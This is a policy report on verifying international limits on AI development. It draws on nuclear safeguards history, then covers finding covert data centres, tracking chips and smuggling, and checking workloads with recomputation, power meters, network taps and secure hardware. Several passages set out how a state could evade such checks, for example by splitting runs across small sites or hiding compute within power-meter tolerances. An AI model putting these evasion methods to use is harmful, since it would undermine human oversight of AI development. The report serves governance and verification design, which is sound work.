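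The significant quantity also determines how many cans inspectors check on each visit. If four of the 400 cans are empty, the chance that a random sample of *n* cans misses all four is roughly (1 − *n*/400)⁴. The IAEA's "high" standard is a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty can, which requires checking 175 cans. For its "low" standard of 20 percent, 22 are enough. A thief could instead take 20 grams from every can. A quick check might miss this, but every can would be 1 percent short, so inspectors could discover the theft by measuring a few cans very accurately.

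Critics cited by Baker think the official quantities are two to eight times too high. If 2 kg were enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to notice a single missing can, and they would need to check 360 of the 400 cans to have a 90 percent chance of doing so. The monthly goal is also rather loose, because a state that emptied four cans the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the next one. The IAEA accepts even longer intervals in countries where it is satisfied that no secret nuclear activities exist, because anyone who took the material there would have nowhere to process it and would need more time.

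Accounting is less exact when the material is a liquid or powder moving through a plant. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 8 kg. The IAEA calls the difference between the recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for", and it lists hiding a theft within that difference as one method a state might use.

### Iraq and the problem of undeclared sites

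In about fifty years, according to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard agreements with NPT members. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq came close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Outsiders learned how close it had come only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The standard safeguards also failed to detect secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

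The governments that negotiated those safeguards had designed them to check declared facilities. Baker collects several explanations from experts. Negotiators apparently expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, and thought that most countries would struggle to master every stage of nuclear production. They also believed that no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iraq disproved the first assumption, and the second stopped being true as nuclear technology spread.

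After Iraq, the IAEA began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It started using existing powers, such as taking environmental samples, and in 1997 it adopted a model supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that sign the protocol report much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although a government can say it cannot grant access and offer other evidence.

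The protocol helps inspectors investigate suspicious places, but the IAEA depends largely on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify them. The agency is also slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries that had both a standard agreement and a protocol in force.

### When inspectors found violations

In their first inspections in North Korea, IAEA inspectors found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the NPT and later tested nuclear weapons. The accounting had exposed the false declaration, but other governments failed to find an effective response.

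Baker judges from Iran's conduct that it is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying the Additional Protocol, though Iran denies seeking a bomb. After the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear deal, but while Iran was still applying the protocol, inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three suspected sites, some of which the IAEA had learned about from other governments. Iran struggled to explain the particles. The samples showed that undeclared work had taken place, but as of 2022 Iran's limited cooperation had prevented inspectors from establishing the details. By then, Iran had stopped applying the protocol and was openly enriching uranium to nearly weapons-grade levels.

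Baker concludes that the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, while weaker, earlier versions had several. This is encouraging, but few countries have tested the strongest systems. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the countries most likely to cheat can refuse to sign it. Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a violation that a government had kept secret. He thinks there are few such cases, because a country that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one.

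### The end of the missile treaties

Neither the INF Treaty nor New START is still in force. From 2013, the United States complained that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, and it later identified the missile involved as the 9M729. Russia repeatedly denied any violation (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). The United States formally withdrew in 2019 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*). The INF inspections had ended in 2001, after 13 years, so the Americans had to detect the missile with their own satellites and intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that these were adequate, but detecting the missile did not bring Russia back into compliance.

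New START ended more gradually. Russia refused inspections in 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but Russia stopped sending the required data. American estimates then became less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspectors with access to the missiles could have gathered much firmer evidence.

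In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking about a successor.

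### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect the tremor from an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

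Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. Suppose 50 tremors a year had been ambiguous and one had been a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have found it 6 percent of the time with three visits and 14 percent with seven. Both chances are low, so the value of the inspections would have depended on how well other intelligence narrowed the choice of sites. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground testing legal.

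Better instruments later made such tests much easier to detect. An international network of about 300 sensor stations picked up all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, even though the 1996 treaty that established the network has never entered into force.

### What Baker thought would carry over to AI

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, considers rules on large training runs that use specialised chips in data centres. He suggests equipping the chips with a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips were present and that nobody had altered the mechanism.

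Baker asks whether nuclear agreements overcame objections similar to those likely to be raised against verifying AI development. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be similar to that of nuclear inspections, or lower.

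His optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without revealing what the chips are computing. Governments would also have to set up a limited system early, with powers that they could easily expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, at first inspected only research reactors and later covered whole countries. IAEA members could adopt some improvements by majority vote. Others needed ratification country by country, which took years longer and left gaps that remain today. Starting with a limited system that can easily be expanded is useful advice for anyone drafting an AI agreement, but the nuclear expansion took decades. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962 and adopted the Additional Protocol 35 years later, in 1997.

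Baker makes a good case that no single obstacle would be unprecedented, but a weaker one for expecting an AI agreement to overcome all of them at once. He concentrated on chips partly because algorithms and data are harder to track, so his findings offer little help with verifying a ban on research. War on the Rocks points to another difference from AI: some missile treaties rested partly on both sides accepting parity. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to accept limits or inspectors.

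### Five conditions that helped

Several features of nuclear weapons and of the governments that own them made verification easier, though none of these conditions held perfectly.

1. The objects were scarce and countable. A missile is a large object that can carry its own number, and a bomb needs kilograms of material that few plants can produce. Accounting is weaker for liquids and powders.

2. They had a distinctive physical signature. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation and leave particles behind, and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground. Where the signature was ambiguous, as with the tremors in 1963, governments needed inspectors to settle the question.

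3. The path to breakout was slow. A state that takes material from a reactor store needs weeks or months to make weapon parts from it, and has usually spent years building the plants to do so. This gives other countries a response window, although for plutonium metal it may be little more than a week.

4. Inspectors could check compliance without learning the most sensitive secrets. They counted warheads under a cover and measured missiles at Votkinsk from outside the factory. States still worried about what each extra inspection might reveal, and limited access accordingly.

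5. States had direct control over what they had promised to limit. The superpowers owned their missiles and bases, so a government could order an officer to open a door. Civilian nuclear plants often belong to companies, but governments can require them to keep accounts and admit inspectors. The same control allowed Moscow to shut American inspectors out when it no longer wanted them there.

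## Could a hidden training site be found?

A government that suspects a covert AI project can search for the data centre, or it can account for the world's AI chips and try to trace any that are missing. Both are harder than finding and counting nuclear weapons. Every chip has a serial number, but there are millions of them and one person can carry several. The largest AI supercomputers use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the site must release. However, a data centre emits no radiation and leaves no tell-tale particles.

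### How big a covert run would have to be

The chance of finding a hidden site depends mostly on its size. Suppose a government wants to secretly train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the main limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and no chip breaks down, a site with 100,000 chips would finish in about 145 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the site would draw about 140 megawatts (MW). This is close to the 150 MW that Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser give for a cluster of this size in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

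| H100s | Power | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 145 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 4 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 40 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 400 years | 9½ months |

Training the larger model soon therefore requires a very large site. But 1,000 chips could finish a run just over the draft treaty's limit in about a month, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

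If better methods keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, after two years 10,000 chips could train a model that matches the larger one in a little over five months.

### Looking for the building

Outsiders can already find and measure many large sites. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their capacity with the help of permits and company disclosures, as described in its *Methodology*. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

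Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a training site from above, but it is less distinctive at smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares sites of different sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per chip. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small stands out, because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to nine times that size have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

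Koopmanschap and Barten report a small test that supports this. A program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

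Electricity records are less distinctive. A chip cluster draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 such mines. The world also has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, most of them doing other kinds of computing. An analyst who finds a steady 10 MW load therefore knows where to look, but not what is inside. The analyst also needs the local power company's help, and a cheating state can forbid that help or generate its own power.

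In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher, who later helped write the draft treaty, and Lisa Thiergart are less hopeful about finding sites. They assume that the cheater is a capable state willing to spend billions of dollars on concealment. They think searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but that such a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which would draw about 6 MW. They expect the search to become harder because the work chips do per watt grows by about 60% each year.

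The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because Koopmanschap and Barten's more optimistic figure assumes no concealment. They say that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can fully rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger site would be difficult to hide. The 140 MW site in the example would therefore be risky for a cheater, and the 14 MW site might well go undetected.

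A site is often easiest to spot during construction. Teague and colleagues found that the fabrication yards and cable-laying ships needed to build a secret data centre on the sea floor would probably reveal it. They consider an underground site or one in an ordinary industrial building more likely. But even a well-hidden building needs regular visits from technicians, and any who know its purpose could tell someone. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

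Informants can reveal small sites as well as large ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends whistleblower programmes alongside infrared images, inspections of suspicious buildings and records from companies that supply specialised data-centre parts. If satellites had a 50 percent chance of exposing a site, and informants and supplier records each had a 40 percent chance, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one would succeed, assuming their failures were independent. Their failures might be linked, however, because a state careful enough to hide a site from satellites will probably also choose its staff and suppliers carefully.

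Public searches still miss much of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch had located buildings housing only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it had looked only for the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch concedes that some data centres are too obscure for it to find, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant compute.

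### Splitting a run between sites

During training, chips must constantly share their results, so developers normally put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Distributed training lets chips in different places work on one model. Google did this when it trained Gemini across several data centres linked by fast connections. Researchers have since reduced how much data the sites need to exchange, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so they do not prove that the largest runs would work this way over ordinary connections.

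If splitting a training run across sites did work, a cheater could replace one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000. Each would draw about 7 MW, below the size at which Clymer's program reliably recognised data centres. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a run might make it 30 percent more expensive, which a determined state could easily afford. If the extra cost came entirely from longer running time, the example run would take about 190 days instead of 145.

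But splitting the run also gives the cheater more chances of being caught, because twenty sites need more staff and deliveries than one. If each site had even a 10 percent chance of being exposed, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 88 percent. The cheater might still prefer those odds, because other governments could mistake a single exposed site of 5,000 chips for a minor violation.

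*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or monitor smaller clusters. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or rely on their intelligence agencies. A skilled cheater might evade detection by internet providers, and monitoring smaller clusters would bring inspectors into many more ordinary businesses.

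*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, outsiders could within a decade be unable to detect frontier training runs by their physical signs. It also cites a more fundamental objection from a critic named Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling all such computing. He would be right if people could train frontier models on ordinary office computers, but as long as they need specialised chips, a government that knows where those chips are can account for 20 small clusters as well as one large one.

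### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. AI uses less than a fifth of data centre power, so most visits would be wasted if inspectors went to every large data centre, and some of the buildings would house classified government networks. AI chips are a much narrower target and come from very few places.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips. By comparison, Teague and colleagues report that about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized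 submarines.

Several countries have built secret plants to make nuclear material, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years. The difficulty of hiding such a factory is the best reason for optimism about verification. In the worst case, governments could stop all production of these chips by closing a handful of plants.

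Having so few suppliers also makes false accounts easier to expose. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory and the three memory makers report selling 8 million stacks in a year. Chip companies should then have made about 1 million chips. If they declare only 900,000, inspectors can ask whether the other 800,000 stacks were faulty, are sitting in a warehouse or went into undeclared chips. A company hiding 100,000 chips would need its suppliers to falsify their sales records too.

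China's own chips are harder to account for because they come from factories that foreign inspectors do not visit. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The gap in accounting is therefore small for now, but American negotiators would need access to Chinese factories to close it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

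Ownership is concentrated as well. About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to particular owners. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to roughly a million. That is a rough and generous upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, since a million chips would be enough for ten sites like the one in the example.

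Those figures come from public information, which can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026 that cut its estimate of the world's stock of AI chips by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, used as a common unit for counting different chips.) Inspectors with access to companies' sales records could make much more accurate estimates.

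### Checking that chips stay where they are

Once governments have a register, they need to know that chips have not moved. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare several ways to check this. They write about American export controls, which require companies to get permission to sell advanced chips to China, but they suggest that a treaty could use the same methods.

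Auditors can trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. This is cheap and exposes careless smugglers, but people can forge documents. Visits to data centres are more reliable, but dummy equipment can fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers that carried the right labels and serial numbers, while the real ones were already in China. Inspectors therefore need to switch equipment on and, ideally, verify each chip's identity using a secret key built into it.

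Another idea is to select registered chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would be very difficult if the chips were in another country. If 2 percent of a country's 100,000 registered chips had disappeared, 100 random requests would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. However, this check would not cover chips that were never registered.

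A chip's location could also be checked remotely by a server at a known place that sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers at most $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing a version, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

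This method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it would not detect the theft of chips from a warehouse. It also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses another machine to reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states, and they think secure replacements would take at least two years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on visits and cameras.

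### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls are a real test of how well governments can track chips, and the results so far are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of the AI compute in China.

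Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news reports, and it estimated sales by dealers inside China. The two methods gave similar results, around 530,000 and 700,000, but this agreement is only modest support because both probably count some of the same chips. Known allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and few courts have ruled on them. Epoch inferred the rest from the share of smuggling that comes to light, which it thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

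Other evidence suggests that the trade in banned chips is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In late 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for these chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data unreliable.

A single case of suspected smuggling can involve as many chips as a frontier training cluster. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch estimates that the difference could amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, although nobody has publicly shown that those chips reached China. Investigators also tend to learn about smuggling late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes several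 prosecutions, including one over more than $300 million of servers, in which investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the chips' route months or years later.

These figures cast doubt on the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Smuggled chips alone may be twice the remaining 1.5 percent. But smugglers hide chips from American officials, not necessarily from Chinese ones. Selling the chips inside China is legal, and dealers advertise them openly, so the Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted to. The United States would struggle to check China's declaration. If China declared 700,000 smuggled chips, American officials could not tell whether that was all of them or less than half.

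Better records would help track chips that have not been made yet. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power of the world's total stock grew at the same rate, chips made before a register began would account for only 16 percent of it two years later. But hidden chips from before the register would remain usable for a long time. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips cited by Avellar and Grunewald, the operators had to replace only about 0.45 percent a year.

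## Can inspectors tell what declared chips are doing?

A register shows where a country's chips are, but not whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI agents that do research. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre doesn't reveal its purpose from the outside. Workload verification means telling these activities apart, even when the operator tries to disguise one as another.

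### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

At an honest site, an inspector with data on traffic and chip use could probably tell pretraining from inference, because the two use chips differently. In pretraining, every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. During inference, chips work in small groups that serve different customers and exchange little data with each other. Generating text also leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, because the chip spends its time fetching the model's weights from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) puts the share in use below 10 percent for graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose chips that developers use for both pretraining and inference.

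Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, because the model has to generate attempts by inference before the developer can train on them. After each training step, the developer copies the new weights to the chips that generate the next attempts.

By the rule of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so training accounts for most of the arithmetic. But the chips may still spend most of their time on inference. Suppose generation uses 5 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity and the training step uses 40 percent. For each token, generation takes 40 units of chip time (2/0.05) and training takes 15 (6/0.4), so the chips spend 73 percent of their time on inference. If the developer discards three-quarters of the attempts and learns only from the rest, inference's share of the time rises to 91 percent.

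The two steps can also happen in different buildings. A trillion tokens of text take up only a few terabytes and fit on a handful of disks, so a company could use a declared data centre to generate attempts and a hidden one to train on them. Inspectors at the declared site would see only inference. To catch this, they would have to check whose requests the model was answering and where the answers went. The AI Futures Project's stopgap rule, under which all compute serves outside customers, depends on that check.

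Inference can also partly replace training, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, treats the two as substitutes. The easier the substitution becomes, the less inspectors achieve by checking only for training. Research agents are even harder to identify because the chips running them are doing ordinary inference, so an inspector would have to read what the agents were writing.

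### Four questions and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 study led by Mauricio Baker, who also wrote the study of nuclear verification, divides the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the declared work really happen as the operator described it?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the operator have other chips?

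A cheater needs to get past inspectors on only one of these. If inspectors would catch a false description 95 percent of the time but extra work on declared chips only 30 percent of the time, a sensible cheater would describe the declared work honestly and run the forbidden work alongside it. The whole system would then have a 30 percent chance of catching the violation.

Baker and his co-authors propose six "layers" of verification. They think inspectors could answer all four questions using any one layer, if it were fully developed, so a state that defeated one would still face the other five.

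| Layer | What inspectors could learn | What they would have to trust | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and data each chip used | The chip's design and manufacture | Versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | The taps and the computers that analyse the data | Engineers still had to design suitable taps or find existing ones |
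| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | The sensors, sealed servers and a separate cluster for rechecking | Retrofitting looked possible, with basic problems unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | That somebody who knows will talk | Little preparation needed |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | That accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Little preparation needed |
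| National intelligence | What agencies can intercept, observe or learn from sources | The agencies, whose claims outsiders struggle to check | Already in use |

The study covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement error. Inspectors could therefore meet all the study's goals and still miss violations of a treaty with a low limit. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the main limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

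### Declarations and recomputed samples

To verify a workload, inspectors start with the operator's own account of it. This includes the operator's models, training data, code and records of how customers used the models, along with intermediate results that let inspectors check the account. Computers that both sides trust would examine this material, so inspectors would learn whether the account holds up without seeing the operator's secrets.

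During a training run, the operator saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code calculated from the file. If the operator later alters or replaces a checkpoint, its hash will no longer match. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random. For each one, they load the starting checkpoint onto a trusted cluster, rerun the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

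If a run had 1,000 intervals and the operator had invented 50 of them, 45 random checks would catch at least one false interval 90 percent of the time. The checks would use 4.5 percent as much compute as the original run. For a run on 100,000 chips, that means keeping 4,500 trusted chips busy for the length of the run. Inspectors who only wanted to catch an operator that had invented a tenth of the run would need only 22 checks.

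Inspectors can test inference in the same way, by rerunning a sample of customers' requests and comparing the answers. The answers will rarely match perfectly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them slightly differently, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences unless the operator sets up its software to give repeatable results. A cheater could also design the declared code or data to pass the check while doing something else. Baker's team lists testing for such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

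Cryptographers have developed an alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator prove mathematically that it ran a certain model without revealing the weights. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites work from the same year in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs using little compute.

The bigger weakness is that all these methods confirm only the work an operator declares. Suppose a company needs 70 percent of its chips to serve customers but claims it needs all of them. Every request that inspectors rerun will pass the check, but they will learn nothing about what the other 30 percent are doing.

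### Power meters

To find undeclared work on declared chips, inspectors need an independent estimate of the total work the chips do. Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could meter the power supply and compare the reading with the energy the declared work should use. The meter sits outside the chips, where the operator's software cannot alter the reading. Engineers could add meters to existing data centres.

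Kimpson and his co-authors tested how well this would work against a cheater, using Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers being multiplied, how precisely the chip stores them, where it fetches them from and what voltage it runs at. The operator controls all of these, so it can do the declared work in the way that uses the least energy, let inspectors assume that it used a more energy-intensive way, and use the difference for hidden work.

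The energy available limits the hidden work, which Kimpson and colleagues express as a fraction of everything the machine could have done in the period:

hidden fraction ≤ *h* × (*r*high − *r*low) / *r*hidden + overhead

Here *h* is the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*high and *r*low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and *r*hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The last term covers energy that the operator can save elsewhere, such as on fans and idle chips. Suppose the declared work fills half the machine's capacity, each declared operation could use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden operation uses 0.5. Ignoring the last term, the operator could hide 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8)/0.5, or 40 percent of the machine's capacity.

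The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. This limit is looser than it seems, because an A100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on the 16-bit numbers developers often use in training.

On the A100 measurements, the worst-case limit on hidden operations was 116 percent of what the whole machine could have performed in the declared format. That figure assumes every unknown takes the value that best suits a cheater, and a real machine might not allow all of those values at once. But the team also found a schedule of work that hid at least 41 percent while using the same energy as an honest one. When inspectors had more information and could rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent at best.

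Whether this is enough depends on what the agreement bans. If the same percentages applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, an operator hiding 41 percent could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the previous section in slightly less than a year. An operator hiding 5.9 percent would need almost seven years for that run, but only five days to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Power meters combined with recomputation might therefore be enough to verify a ban on frontier-scale training at a single site, but not a cap as low as the draft treaty's.

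These results come from one type of chip. The limit may overstate the danger because 8-bit integer operations are less useful for training. But Kimpson's team assumed a perfect meter and a truthful declaration, and an operator that faked some of its declared work could hide more.

### Network taps and bandwidth limits

Inspectors could learn more from the data that chips send each other. Under this proposal, both sides would vet a device that copies the traffic between chips, and a trusted computer would compare the copy with the declared work. A large training run would be hard to conduct without leaving evidence, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. The host would want assurance that the device could not leak its models, and the inspectors would need to know that the host had not routed some traffic around it.

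Engineers could add simple taps to existing chips, but the most secure versions need redesigned hardware around each chip. Nobody has yet established how to verify from a cluster's traffic that it ran the declared work and nothing else, which Baker and his co-authors list as an open problem.

Governments could instead limit how much data chips can exchange, so that inspectors would not have to interpret it. Suppose a data centre has fast links inside groups of 64 chips but only one gigabyte a second between groups. Pretraining the 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this report across many groups would require moving about 200 gigabytes between them at each step, which would take 200 seconds. Over a million steps, moving the data alone would take more than six years. A single group of 64 H100s training alone would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Customers would hardly notice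 the limit, because a million tokens of text a second need only a few megabytes.

The protection depends on developers having to exchange data at every step. If they could exchange it only once every 500 steps, the transfers in this example would take less than five days. The start-ups that train models across continents already reduce communication, though only for models far smaller than those at the frontier. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because the attempts are text and pass easily through a slow link. Inspectors would also have to use seals, cameras and visits to make sure that nobody laid another cable.

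### Security features inside the chips

A chip could in principle keep its own record of everything it does. A feature called secure boot ensures that the chip starts only with approved system software. That software records which programs and data the chip uses, and signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors who trusted the signature would know almost exactly what had run, with much less uncertainty than if they relied on a power meter.

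A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors test a model without taking a copy. The inspectors and the operator agree on a program in advance. The inspectors then encrypt their test questions, and the operator encrypts the model's weights, so that only this program, running on a particular chip, can read them. The chip runs the program and signs the result, and neither side sees the other's data.

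Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of this technology. The UK's AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot is evidence that the method works with a willing company, but a state that owns the chips and wants to break into them is a much harder case.

*Beyond Training* considers a narrower use, in which secure hardware certifies which model produced an answer. It rates this as possible in the near term, because the hardware exists and AI companies just don't offer the feature to customers who use their models over the internet. These certificates could help confirm that chips were serving an approved model, if the hardware really was secure.

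That condition is the weakest part of the on-chip approach. China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States chips designed by Huawei. Baker's team suggests publishing the designs and scanning finished chips to check that they match, but nobody has yet worked out a reliable method. The team also expects that attackers could defeat current versions of Confidential Computing. Simpler records, such as counters showing how busy a chip is, are also vulnerable because the operator controls the hardware that produces them. Kimpson and his co-authors cite a 2026 experiment in which programs that recognised workloads from such records became less accurate when the operator disguised the work.

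Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure chips are at least two years away, and those chips would then have to replace the existing ones. This would happen quickly in a growing industry, but if a pause stopped chip production, most chips would still be the old, insecure ones.

### Relying on the people who run the chips

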